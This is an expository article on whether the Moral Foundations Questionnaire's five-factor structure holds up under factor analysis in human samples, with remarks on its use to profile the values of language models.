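# The disputed factor structure of moral questionnaires and their use to profile the values of language models

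## What moral questionnaires measure and how factor analysis tests them

Psychologists wrote the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to describe what people care about when they judge right and wrong. Its 30 scored items cover five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers now also give it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and report the scores as a model's moral or political profile.

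A researcher typically asks a model to rate each of the thirty items in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* from 0 to 5, then averages the ratings in five groups of six. Suppose the averages are 4.3 for care, 4.5 for fairness, 2.0 for loyalty, 2.3 for authority and 1.3 for purity. The average politically moderate American scores about 3.4, 3.4, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.1, according to the scoring sheet that Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) attached to the questionnaire. According to the same sheet, liberals generally score a bit above moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the rest, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern. The researcher therefore calls the model liberal because its scores fit the liberal pattern.

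Anyone who averages six answers and labels the result "purity" assumes that the six items measure one thing and that the other 24 items measure something else. The purity items concern decency, disgusting acts (twice), acts that God would approve of, unnatural acts and chastity. An atheist who is easily disgusted and a devout believer who is not could get the same average, which would hide the difference between them. Factor analysis is the usual way to test the assumption, and psychologists who have run it on this questionnaire disagree about how many things the items measure.

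### Where the five foundations came from

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, the first statement of moral foundations theory, drew their list of foundations from existing research rather than from a factor analysis. They compared five works by other scholars, two on what is universal in human societies, two on what varies between cultures, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations to which, according to these works, people or chimpanzees react with clear approval or disapproval, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. All five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. Haidt and Joseph argued for purity separately, from research on disgust and from many religions' rules about food, sex and corpses. They proposed that evolution has prepared humans to develop these four kinds of intuition, and that each culture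 builds its own virtues on them. Later versions of the theory split hierarchy into loyalty and authority, making five foundations.

Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, compare the foundations to taste receptors, since cuisines differ enormously but all have to please tongues with the same few receptors. They trace the theory largely to anthropology, particularly to Richard Shweder's finding that people in India moralized about duty, community and the sacred as well as harm and rights. The theory was later applied to politics and is now best known for describing differences between American liberals and conservatives, but Graham and colleagues insist that they did not derive the list of foundations from those differences. The political reading of the scores goes back to *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and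 Nosek, 2009).

Moral foundations theorists acknowledge that they do not know how many foundations there are, only that there is more than one, and they expected their list to change. They also hold that nobody can measure a foundation directly. A high purity score means that a person's morality, as shaped by growing up in a particular place, relies heavily on ideas related to purity. Researchers infer the innate part from evidence across many cultures.

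The theory also sorts the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are called individualizing because they centre on the individual, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they centre on the group. Older papers tend to use "harm" for care and "ingroup" for loyalty, and many newer ones use "sanctity" for purity.

### The questionnaire

The 30-item version, the MFQ-30, dates from July 2008 and was made by cutting ten weak items from a longer draft. Fifteen relevance items each name a consideration, such as whether somebody behaved cruelly (a care item), and respondents rate how relevant it is to judging right and wrong, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". In the other half, respondents agree or disagree with fifteen judgment statements, such as one about taking pride in the history of one's country (a loyalty item). Each foundation has three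 items in each half. Both scales have six points, and the agreement scale has no midpoint, so a respondent with no opinion still has to lean one way.

Two further items serve only to catch inattentive respondents. One is whether someone was good at math, which everybody should rate as irrelevant, and the other is the statement that doing good is better than doing bad, which everybody should agree with. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) dropped respondents who rated the first at least "somewhat relevant" or disagreed with the second.

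The official key adds up the six answers for each foundation, which gives a score from 0 to 30. Many researchers take the mean instead, which doesn't change the ordering. Means can be misread, however, because studies code the scale differently. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* codes the answers from 1 to 6 rather than 0 to 5, so a mean of 3.3 there corresponds to 2.3 on the original scale. On every item, more relevance or agreement means a higher score, which causes problems later on.

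### The factor model

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from the way answers vary together. If people who rate cruelty as highly relevant also tend to rate emotional suffering as highly relevant, one explanation is that both ratings depend on how much a person cares about harm. The factor model is that explanation written as an equation:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of one respondent's answers, each measured from the average answer to that item, and ξ is the respondent's position on each factor. Λ is a table with a row for each item and a column for each factor. Each entry, called a loading, is the strength of the link between that item and that factor. The term ε is the part of each answer that the factors do not account for, such as the effect of a quirk of wording or a slip.

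Nobody observes ξ, so nobody can check the equation for a single respondent. What an analyst can check is a consequence of it. Multiply x by its own transpose and average over all respondents. If the leftovers are unrelated to the factors, the cross terms vanish, and the covariances between items have to be

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

where Φ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, Θ those of the leftovers, and the prime marks a transpose. The left side comes from data and the right side from theory. It follows that factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. One set of thirty answers, from a person or from a language model, has no covariances in it at all.

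In an invented example, two care items have loadings of .8 and .7 on a care factor, two purity items have loadings of .7 and .6 on a purity factor, and the factors correlate at .3. With all variances set to 1, the model's predicted correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For two items on different factors, it is that product times .3.

| | Care 1 | Care 2 | Purity 1 | Purity 2 |
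|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care 1 | 1 | .56 | .17 | .14 |
| Care 2 | .56 | 1 | .15 | .13 |
| Purity 1 | .17 | .15 | 1 | .42 |
| Purity 2 | .14 | .13 | .42 | 1 |

The table contains six different correlations, and the analyst chose five numbers to fit them: four loadings and the correlation between the factors. That leaves one constraint that data could violate, and it involves the four correlations between care and purity items. The correlation of Care 1 with Purity 1, multiplied by that of Care 2 with Purity 2, must equal the correlation of Care 1 with Purity 2, multiplied by that of Care 2 with Purity 1. Both products are about .021 here, and they would be equal under any other choice of loadings.

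Suppose that Care 1 and Purity 1 are both relevance items, and that some people rate nearly everything as very relevant. The correlation between the two items might rise from .17 to .40. The first product would then be .050 while the second stayed at .021, so no loadings could reproduce the data. The analyst can tell that the model is wrong but not why, because the same pattern would result from the shared format or from a real moral concern that both items measure and the theory omits.

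A factor model's degrees of freedom are the number of ways the data can contradict it. They equal the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The 30 items of the MFQ-30 have 465 variances and covariances. A model with five correlated factors estimates 70 quantities (30 loadings, 30 leftover variances and 10 correlations between factors), which leaves 395 degrees of freedom.

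The example was a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and fixes all other loadings at zero. In an exploratory analysis, every item may load on every factor, and the analyst uses the data to choose the number of factors. For any invertible matrix T, replacing Λ with ΛT and Φ with T⁻¹Φ(T′)⁻¹ leaves ΛΦΛ′ unchanged, so infinitely many tables of loadings fit equally well. Analysts pick the most readable, usually one in which each item loads strongly on a single factor. Exploratory analysis can therefore find a structure that no theorist had in mind, but that structure partly reflects the analyst's preference for readable tables. Confirmatory analysis removes most of this freedom, and its model can fail to fit the data. When that happens, analysts often adjust the model and fit it to the same data again. This makes the analysis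 exploratory, so the adjusted model needs to be tested on a new sample.

### How well is well enough

A computer program picks the loadings that bring the model's covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. The remaining gap, scaled up by the sample size, is the chi-square statistic, χ². If the model is correct, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom, df. But hardly any model is exactly correct, and large samples expose even trivial errors. Kenny (2024) notes in *Measuring Model Fit* that with 400 or more respondents, the chi-square test almost always rejects the model. Researchers therefore rely on fit indices, which are meant to measure how wrong a model is. The two main indices both start from the excess, χ² − df, which is set to zero if it is negative.

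RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents. RMSEA is the excess misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size; lower is better, and zero is perfect. The CFI, which Peter Bentler introduced in *Comparative fit indexes in structural models* (1990), compares the factor model with a null model, marked with a subscript zero, in which all items are uncorrelated. A CFI of .80 means that the factor model removes 80 percent of the null model's excess misfit, and 1 is the best possible value.

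The RMSEA and the CFI can disagree about the same model because they judge fit against different standards. For example, an invented χ² of 1,817 for the five-factor model of the MFQ-30, with 395 degrees of freedom and 1,001 respondents, gives an RMSEA of .06. The CFI is .95 if the null model's χ² is 28,875, but .80 if it is 7,545. The factor model's misfit is the same in both cases, and only the strength of the correlations between items differs. *Understanding the Comparative Fit Index* (Van Laar and Braeken, 2021) makes the CFI's dependence on these correlations its central point. When all items load equally on one factor, loadings of .7 give correlations of .49 between items, but loadings of .3 give correlations of only .09, which leave little room for any factor model to improve on the null model. Kenny advises against computing the CFI when the null model's RMSEA is below .158, and in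 the second case above it is about .13.

A low CFI beside a decent RMSEA is therefore ambiguous. The factors may be the wrong ones, or the items may correlate only weakly. Even in the second case, averaging the items is hard to justify, because items that barely correlate are a poor measure of anything they share.

A model is usually said to fit well if its CFI is at least about .95 and its RMSEA at most about .06. Both cut-offs come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler, who generated data from known models, fitted correct and incorrect models to each dataset, and checked which values distinguished the two. According to McNeish's (2023) reconstruction of their reasoning, a good cut-off rejects about 95 percent of the wrong models and no more than about 5 percent of the right ones. But the data came from models with three factors and 15 items. Hu and Bentler warned that no single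 value would work in all conditions, and researchers have mostly ignored the warning. Some still accept the older standard of .90 for the CFI. For a questionnaire with 30 items and five proposed factors, the cut-offs are best read as rough guides, though they are still precise enough to distinguish a CFI of .94 from one of .70.

Kenny points out that a model can fit the data well and still be wrong. Quite different models can imply nearly the same covariances, and a model with enough extra factors will fit almost any data.

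### Why a high alpha is not enough

Many papers that use a questionnaire report no factor analysis. They report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the items of one scale agree with each other. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

and if the items all have the same variance this reduces to k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄), where r̄ is the average correlation between two items. Researchers commonly take .70 as acceptable. Readers often take it as evidence that the scale measures one trait, and that does not follow.

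Suppose the six purity items were really two sets of three, one about disgust and one about religion. Let items within a set correlate at .7 and items from different sets not at all. Six of the 15 pairs then correlate at .7 and nine at zero, so the average correlation is .28 and alpha is .70. The scale passes even though it measures two unrelated things. Adding items raises alpha further. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats a calculation by Cortina for a scale with three independent dimensions and correlations of .30 within each. Alpha is .28 with six items and .64 with eighteen. According to *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, agreement between items is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure a single trait. The usual remedy is to run a factor analysis.

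### Response bias and reverse-keyed items

Items can also correlate for reasons unrelated to their content. One is response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item. The best-known form is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Social desirability, the wish to give the answer that looks good, can have a similar effect on a moral questionnaire, where most items describe something that sounds virtuous.

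The effect on the statistics can be large. If respondents had no moral concerns and differed only in how readily they chose high numbers, and every item loaded .5 on that habit, any two items would correlate at .25. A six-item scale would then have an alpha of .67, and a factor analysis would find one general factor, on which all the items load regardless of their foundation. Zakharin and Bates name acquiescence, social desirability and a general concern with morality as possible sources of such shared variation. When a higher answer on every item counts as more moral concern, someone who says yes to everything gets the same scores as someone who cares about everything.

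The standard defence against a habit of agreeing is the reverse-keyed item, on which agreement means less of the trait. An authority scale might include a statement that children should feel free to defy their parents. The scorer flips the answer before adding it in, so a habit of agreeing raises the score on ordinary items, lowers it on reversed ones, and roughly cancels out if there are equal numbers of each. Reversed items have drawbacks, since people misread negations. The MFQ-30 has no reversed items. Its attention checks help only a little, because a respondent who gives the top answer throughout fails the question about math but passes the one about doing good, which a careful reader also endorses.

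### When scores are comparable between groups

A scale that measures one thing in each of two groups may still measure it differently in each. If it measures it the same way in both, the scale has measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. Defining these degrees requires adding an intercept τ for each item to the model, which becomes x = τ + Λξ + ε. The intercept is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on every factor.

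Configural invariance means that the same items load on the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well, so people with the same position on a factor give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Analysts usually test the three in that order, adding one set of equality constraints at a time and checking how much the fit worsens. According to the lecture notes *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, metric invariance allows analysts to compare how widely the groups vary on a factor, but comparing the groups' averages requires scalar invariance.

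One authority item in the MFQ-30 is about men and women having different roles in society. Two countries might respect authority equally but have quite different views on gender. If that alone made answers to this item 1.2 points higher in one country, its mean authority score would be 0.2 points higher, and a reader of the averages would wrongly infer that the countries differed in respect for authority. Calling the model in the opening case liberal because its purity average is below that of moderate Americans also compares averages, so it presupposes scalar invariance between Americans and language models.

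## Factor analyses of the original questionnaire in human samples

Graham and colleagues ran the first large test of the MFQ-30's structure themselves, reporting in 2011 on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, who had completed it online. They fitted models with one to six factors, plus a hierarchical model in which the five foundations depend on two broader factors, individualizing and binding. According to Zakharin and Bates, the five correlated factors that the theory predicts fitted best. The model's RMSEA of .046 was acceptable, but its CFI of .824 missed even the lenient standard of .90. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) add in *Mapping morality with a compass* that the exploratory analysis of the same data had suggested two factors. Later researchers have mostly found the same mixed result in new samples, and they disagree about how to interpret it.

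### Five factors in new samples

The table gives the fit of the five-factor model in eight samples. Six rows come from a list that Zakharin and Bates compiled from earlier papers. The last row is their own sample of students and local people in Edinburgh. The other British row comes from Harper and Rhodes (2021), *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*.

| Sample | Respondents | RMSEA | CFI |
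|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | 26,014 | .048 | .824 |
| New Zealand, 2014 | 3,994 | .063 | .829 |
| Turkey, 2019 | 1,432 | .104 | .850 |
| Finland, 2017 | 874 | .078 | .749 |
| Sweden, 2015 | 540 | .072 | .679 |
| South Korea, 2012 | 478 | .068 | .681 |
| Britain (online recruits), 2021 | 322 | .08 | .73 |
| Britain (Edinburgh), 2021 | 2,039 | .074 | .724 |

The compiled list originally gave Harper and Rhodes a five-factor model with a CFI of .77, but that figure belongs to an early version of their three-factor model. Zakharin and Bates (2024), in *Correction*, replaced the entry with the final three-factor model, whose CFI is .87. The Turkish row pools three samples and combines a high RMSEA with a relatively high CFI, which no other row in the table does. Curry and colleagues cite a CFI of .78 for a different Turkish study.

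No sample reaches a CFI of .90. Bad translation may explain some of the lowest values, but the Edinburgh respondents answered the English original and still had a CFI of .724. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2014), Davies, Sibley and Liu called the New Zealand fit "reasonable" and concluded that the five-factor model holds there. Most other researchers treated a similar CFI as a failure.

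The worst result comes from Belgium. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave 1,496 students a Dutch translation of the 20-item short form. The five-factor model didn't converge, so it produced no usable set of estimates. De Buck and Pauwels attribute this to a very high correlation between the fairness and purity factors, which belong to opposite groups in the theory. The best model that converged had three factors and a CFI of .720. Alphas for the five scales ranged from .41 to .53.

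The same students also answered the Sacredness Scale, a questionnaire built on the same five foundations, which lists acts such as kicking a dog in the head and asks how much money a person would want to do each. The five-factor model fitted these answers well, with a CFI of .940, but a single-factor model already reached .900. When De Buck and Pauwels merged the scales into three, these correlated at .71 to .84. Students who refused money for one kind of act tended to refuse it for all of them, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the five foundations are separate concerns and that the MFQ's wording is the only problem.

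### Two factors or five

Many researchers have abandoned the five separate scales and report only an individualizing score (care and fairness) and a binding score (loyalty, authority and purity). This is tempting because the scales within each group can correlate strongly. In Harper and Rhodes's second sample, loyalty, authority and purity correlated at .63 to .73 with one another, and care correlated with fairness at .59.

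Defenders of the five-factor model correctly reply that it usually fits better than the simpler ones. In the Edinburgh data, the two-factor model has a χ² of 5,148 with 404 degrees of freedom, and the five-factor model has 4,752 with 395. The two-factor model is a special case of the five-factor one, so it can never fit better. But if the two-factor model were correct, the nine extra parameters would lower χ² by only about nine, and they lower it by 396. The five-factor model also fitted better in New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and Finland, and in all four of the other datasets that Zakharin and Bates analysed.

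The improvement over the two-factor model is often small. In Edinburgh the CFI rises from .699 to .724, and in Finland from .728 to .749. A better fit than the two-factor model also shows only that two factors are too few. The items might group in a way that neither model allows.

Curry and colleagues ran exploratory analyses on 1,042 British adults, keeping only factors that accounted for more variance than factors from randomly generated data would. The relevance items gave three factors: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, and a single item about disgust. The judgment items gave five factors, which differed from the theory's five: care with fairness, purity, patriotic authority, family, and a single item on gender roles. In a second sample, of 469 Americans, the relevance items gave two factors, which match the individualizing and binding groups except for one item. Curry and colleagues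 had a rival theory and questionnaire to promote, but their result for the relevance items resembles the exploratory result from 2011.

### Three factors, and an accident of format

Some moral foundations theorists had proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, so Harper and Rhodes added nine liberty items to the questionnaire and gave it to 428 British voters. The random-data comparison suggested five factors, but Harper and Rhodes dropped two that had too few items of their own. They named the remaining three traditionalism, compassion and liberty.

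In a new sample of 322 people, this three-factor structure had a CFI of only .77. Harper and Rhodes then removed items that correlated with others in ways the model did not predict, which left 18 items and raised the CFI to .87. The original five-factor model had a CFI of .73 in the same sample, but the comparison favors the three-factor model because Harper and Rhodes removed its worst items using the same data they used to judge it. Four liberty items remained, with an alpha of .54. Harper and Rhodes call the result preliminary.

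Their tables show that the individualizing items split by question format rather than by foundation, a pattern they do not pursue. All five items in the final compassion factor are relevance items, about such things as cruelty, emotional suffering and the denial of rights. The discarded fifth factor consisted of three judgment items about care or fairness: that compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue, that killing a human being can never be right, and that laws should above all treat everyone fairly. The Finnish researchers found a very similar split, with the judgment items for care and fairness forming a separate factor from the relevance items.

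### Factors for the two item formats

If answers depend partly on the format, an analyst can let each item load on two factors, one for its foundation and one for its format. Someone who rates nearly every consideration as highly relevant then scores high on the relevance factor, and the analyst doesn't have to attribute those high ratings to the foundations. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod model, with the foundations as traits and the formats as methods.

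Curry and colleagues fitted such a model to their British data and got a CFI of .910 and an RMSEA of .050. They considered a CFI above .90 acceptable, but Zakharin and Bates require .95 and count the same result as a failure.

The best evidence that format matters comes from Curry and colleagues' own questionnaire, which measures seven kinds of cooperation with relevance and judgment items modelled on those of the MFQ. All seven predicted factors appeared in the British data when they analysed the two formats separately, but the CFI fell below their standard when they combined the formats without allowing for the difference. Mixing formats therefore worsens the fit even of a questionnaire whose factors are otherwise fairly clear, so a low CFI for the full MFQ-30 is not by itself evidence against the foundations.

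Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of the question, *Measuring Morality*, with 464,229 respondents in five samples. They too found that the model fit much better once it included relevance and judgment factors. They recommend using that model rather than following some researchers' proposal to drop the relevance items, and they leave open what the two format factors mean.

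Relevance ratings record people's opinions about what guides their own moral judgment, while judgment items record their actual verdicts. Graham, Haidt and Nosek added the judgment items because they doubted that people's accounts of their own reasoning match how they judge. If they were right, a model that treats item format as noise discards real information. Marsh et al. (2026) list this unclear border between trait and method among the standing problems of multitrait-multimethod models.

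Another way to avoid mixing formats is to analyse the relevance items alone, which has given the five-factor model its best reported fit. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz did this with data from 30 societies. The CFI was .94 in both the Western and non-Western samples, with RMSEAs of .05 and .06 respectively.

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the model fits. When all items share a format, a habit of rating everything as relevant raises every correlation about equally. The model can account for this through stronger correlations among the five factors, so the habit does not noticeably worsen the fit. In the Finnish data, dropping the judgment items raised the CFI from .749 to .923 but barely changed the RMSEA, which went from .078 to .074, so the misfit per degree of freedom was almost the same as before. The CFI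 rose because it compares the model with a null model, which fits the relevance items much worse because they correlate more strongly. Curry and colleagues' exploratory analyses found only two or three factors in these same 15 items.

### Seven foundations and five loadings per item

Zakharin and Bates set out to build a model of the full MFQ-30 that met strict standards of fit. They randomly split their 2,039 respondents into two halves, developed the model on one, and tested it on the other. They started from the multitrait-multimethod model, with five foundations and two formats.

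Zakharin and Bates first added two broad factors, binding and individualizing. In earlier hierarchical models, these factors influenced the foundations, which in turn influenced the answers. Zakharin and Bates instead used a bifactor structure, in which the broad factors act directly on the items and give each item an extra loading.

Next they looked for groups of items that still correlated more than the model predicted, and found two. The first became a factor called sanctity, made up of the purity items on God's approval and chastity and the authority item on the different roles of men and women. The four remaining purity items, which concern decency, disgusting acts and unnatural acts, kept the name purity. The second group became loyalty to country, made up of the loyalty items on love of country and pride in its history and the authority item about a soldier who obeys orders he disagrees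 with. The four remaining loyalty items became loyalty to clan, and the four remaining authority items became hierarchy. Care and fairness kept all their items, so there were seven foundations in total.

Zakharin and Bates next added a factor on which any item could load in either direction. Fairness and care items loaded positively on it, and authority and purity items loaded negatively. The statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing loaded .35. The item on teaching children respect for authority loaded −.54, and the items on gender roles and pride in one's country's history each loaded −.53. Zakharin and Bates call this factor moral tilt and interpret it as a left-right dimension. They had no outside measure to test that interpretation, and they mention social desirability and a preference for social hierarchy as alternatives.

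The last addition was a general factor on which every item had to load positively. It may reflect a general concern with morality or acquiescence, and the two cannot be distinguished without reverse-keyed items.

The result is easiest to see for a single item. In the final model, a person's answer to the chastity item is

x = λ₁(sanctity) + λ₂(binding) + λ₃(judgment format) + λ₄(tilt) + λ₅(general) + ε

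The other items also have five loadings each, making 150 in all. The next table shows how the model changes with each addition. The parameter counts include 30 item means, which do not constrain the correlations.

| Model | Parameters | CFI, training | RMSEA, training | CFI, holdout | RMSEA, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations, two formats | 130 | .843 | .057 | .828 | .061 |
| + binding and individualizing | 161 | .901 | .048 | .883 | .053 |
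| + two new foundations | 172 | .918 | .044 | .901 | .049 |
| + moral tilt | 202 | .950 | .036 | .936 | .042 |
| + general factor | 232 | .963 | .033 | .956 | .036 |

Zakharin and Bates then fitted the final model to both halves together and got a CFI of .964, against .724 for the plain five-factor model. The published χ² values allow a check of the RMSEAs:

Five-factor model: √[(4752.32 − 395) / (395 × 2038)] = .074

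Final model: √[(829.19 − 263) / (263 × 2038)] = .0325

Both match the reported values, .074 and .032, to within rounding. The excess of χ² over its degrees of freedom falls from 4,357 to 566.

The two format factors account for 1,819 of that drop, or nearly half, and leave the theory's five foundations unchanged. The two new foundations, the paper's main result, raised the CFI in the training half from .901 to .918, a smaller gain than came from either the broad binding and individualizing factors or the tilt factor. These differences depend partly on the order in which the factors were added. Still, the five-factor model's misfit in these data came mostly from what it left out, and comparatively little from how it assigned items to foundations.

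### What the good fit is worth

Some evidence supports the final model. Each step improved the fit in the holdout half as well as in the training half, so Zakharin and Bates's improvements did not come only from overfitting to a thousand respondents. The model was also the best of those they compared in four further datasets, even by the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for every parameter it uses.

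The holdout test is less strict than it sounds, however, because only the pattern of which items load on which factors carried over from one half to the other. The analysis estimated all 232 parameters again in the holdout half and in every later sample. A flexible enough pattern will fit many datasets if its parameters can change each time. Excluding the means, this model uses 202 parameters to reproduce 465 variances and covariances.

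Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe the same difficulty in psychiatry, where hundreds of studies have used the good fit of a bifactor model as evidence for a single general factor behind all mental illness. They write that such models can fit very different patterns of data, including implausible ones. They therefore attribute the good fit to the statistical model and consider it a weak test of the theory.

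Zakharin and Bates had required a Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) of at least .95, a criterion that is stricter about complexity. The TLI equals 1 − (RMSEA of the model / RMSEA of the null model)², so an extra parameter raises it only if it lowers the model's RMSEA. The final model scored .941 in the combined Edinburgh data and reached .95 in only one of the five datasets, a sample of 7,130 visitors to a moral psychology website. Zakharin and Bates still describe the model as well-fitting by modern standards, which is true of its CFI and RMSEA.

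The seven-foundation model fit worst among 452 students at two Chinese universities, with a CFI of .932, an RMSEA of .053 and a TLI of .887. Zakharin and Bates suggest that cultural differences or wording that does not translate could explain this. The sample was also young, 78 percent female and small for this analysis, with fewer than two respondents per parameter. Adding the two format factors to the five-factor model raised the CFI from .607 to .794, a larger gain than in any other sample. This was the only non-Western sample, so there is very little evidence that the seven foundations apply across cultures.

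Independent findings from other analyses are more persuasive than the fit of any one model. In the Finnish researchers' own nine-factor model (CFI = .866), patriotism and one authority item separated from the rest of loyalty, and religiosity separated from the rest of purity. Curry and colleagues' exploratory analysis similarly produced a factor of patriotic authority. Three groups using different methods thus agree that feelings about one's country are partly distinct from loyalty to people one knows, and two of them agree that the religious items are separate from those on disgust. Researchers disagree about the total number of factors and about how to treat care and fairness. Zakharin and Bates kept care and fairness as two factors, Curry and colleagues and Harper and Rhodes merged them, and the Finnish model divided them partly by format.

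### Whether the low CFI is misleading

Kivikangas and colleagues, who collected the Finnish data, reported the CFI only for completeness and cited Kenny's argument that it can mislead. His threshold for trusting it is a null-model RMSEA of .158. Papers rarely print that figure, but it follows from numbers that they do print. For a five-factor model of 30 items,

RMSEA of null model = RMSEA × √[395 / (435 × (1 − CFI))]

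where 435 is the number of correlations between items. For Finland this gives .149, and for the Edinburgh sample .13. The American data from 2011 come out at .11. In fact every row of the first table falls below Kenny's threshold except the Turkish one, at about .26. The Finnish researchers had a point, then, and it applies to most of this literature: a CFI of .70 or .80 for the MFQ-30 is poor evidence that the five foundations are the wrong ones.

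The questionnaire also does poorly on the RMSEA. Every RMSEA in that table except the American one exceeds the usual limit of .06, even though weak correlations tend to lower the RMSEA by making a wrong model's errors smaller. The weak correlations are also a defect in themselves. In the Finnish data most judgment items loaded below .50 on their foundations, and one fairness item, on the inheritance of rich children, loaded .09, which means the fairness factor accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in answers to it. The same item loads negatively on Harper and Rhodes's traditionalism factor and positively on the moral tilt factor, so it seems to measure people's views on redistribution more than how much they care about fairness. Curry and colleagues found an alpha of .28 for the three fairness judgment items in Britain. An average that includes such items is a rough measure of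 fairness, whatever the right number of factors is.

### How scores change when items move

The choice of factor structure can reverse a comparison between two people. In the invented example below, one respondent is secular, easily disgusted and devoted to friends and family but not to the nation. The other is devout, patriotic and relaxed about most other things. Their answers on the original 0 to 5 scale give them identical scores under the official key.

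| Score | Secular respondent | Devout respondent |
|---|---|---|
| **Official key** | | |
| Loyalty | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Authority | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Purity | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Seven foundations** | | |
| Loyalty to clan | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Loyalty to country | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Hierarchy | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Sanctity | 0.3 | 5.0 |

The secular and devout respondents both score 18 on purity, but they answer the items differently. The secular respondent gives 5 to each disgust item, 4 to decency, 3 to unnatural acts, 0 to God's approval and 1 to chastity. The devout respondent gives 1 to each disgust item, 4 to decency, 2 to unnatural acts, and 5 each to God's approval and chastity. Moving the items on God's approval and chastity to a separate scale reveals the difference that the total hides, because the secular respondent scores 1 on that scale and the devout respondent scores 10.

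Harper and Rhodes's final traditionalism factor has nine items, including both disgust items but not the items on God and chastity. If both respondents rate respect for private property at 3, the secular one scores as more traditional, averaging 3.3 on this factor compared with 2.4 for the devout one.

Simple averages also leave out the format, tilt and general factors. In the full model of Zakharin and Bates, someone scores high on purity if they give higher answers to the purity items than their other answers would predict. A conservative who gives high answers to all the binding items has a high purity score under the official key, but could have an average score in the full model because the broader factors already account for those answers.

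How much the factor structure matters depends on the use. When Harper and Rhodes predicted whether people in their second sample would vote to leave the European Union, the grouping of the items made almost no difference. They classified 85.7 percent correctly with their three factors and 85.9 percent with the original five foundations plus liberty. Wormley and colleagues, with far more data, found that allowing for the two formats changed how strongly the foundations correlate with a range of attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions.

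## Comparisons across populations and the revised questionnaire

Researchers often use the MFQ-30 to compare populations. In 2011 Graham and colleagues reported that respondents from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than Westerners. Atari, Haidt and colleagues point out in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) that all the respondents answered in English on a Western academic website, so they probably did not represent their regions. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) Representative samples alone would not have made the comparison valid, because comparing averages also requires scalar invariance.

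### A gap in scores without a gap in purity

Suppose people in countries A and B care equally about purity, so the average position on the purity factor is zero in both. All six purity items load at .8 in both countries. In A, the average answer to every item is 2. In B, religious language is part of everyday talk, so people answer the items about God's approval and chastity one point higher than people in A with the same concern for purity.

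| | Each of the other four items | God's approval | Chastity | Purity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Country B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

The scores differ by a third of a point even though the countries do not differ in purity. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each country has 200 respondents, the gap is more than three standard errors, and a researcher would report it as highly significant.

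The individual items give the problem away. According to the model, the average answer to item i in group g is

E(xᵢ) = τᵢ + λᵢκ_g

where κ_g is the group's average position on the factor. If people in B really cared more about purity, all six answers would rise by the same amount, since the loadings are equal. A rise of .33 on every item would reproduce the gap in scores, but it is too large for four of the items and .67 too small for the other two. A test of scalar invariance forces the intercepts to be equal and registers this misfit.

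The test would not detect a shift that was equal across items. If people in B chose answers a third of a point higher on all six items without differing on the factor, the data would look the same as if B's average on the factor were .42 higher (one third divided by .8).

Uneven intercepts can also mean that the analyst has left out a factor. If Zakharin and Bates are right that the items on God's approval and chastity measure sanctity, then B differs from A in sanctity, and the intercepts look unequal only because the analyst treated six items as one scale.

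### Tests of the original questionnaire

| Groups compared | Items | Highest level of invariance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | 20-item short form | None |
| 30 societies, in two blocs | Relevance items | Configural |
| Black and White Americans | Each foundation tested separately | Metric |
| Iran and the United States | Persian and English versions | None |

Two psychologists at the University of Oregon ran the 27-country test on about 8,000 people at universities. They divided the countries at random into three sets of nine, each spread over the world's regions, so that they could fix problems with the model in one set and test the revised model on another. The model needed fixing because at least one estimated correlation between two factors exceeded 1 in all nine countries of the first set. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that the data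 cannot separate the two factors.

The Oregon researchers then removed differences between national averages, pooled the nine countries and looked for the solution closest to the published five factors. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on their own foundation. Of the five factors, only fairness drew substantially on both relevance and judgment items. A new model based on these loadings ran in six countries of the second set and two of the third. In the six, with 1,906 respondents in total, the CFI was .870 when only the structure had to match, .819 with equal loadings and .621 with equal intercepts. Analysts commonly treat a fall of more than .010 between steps as a failure.

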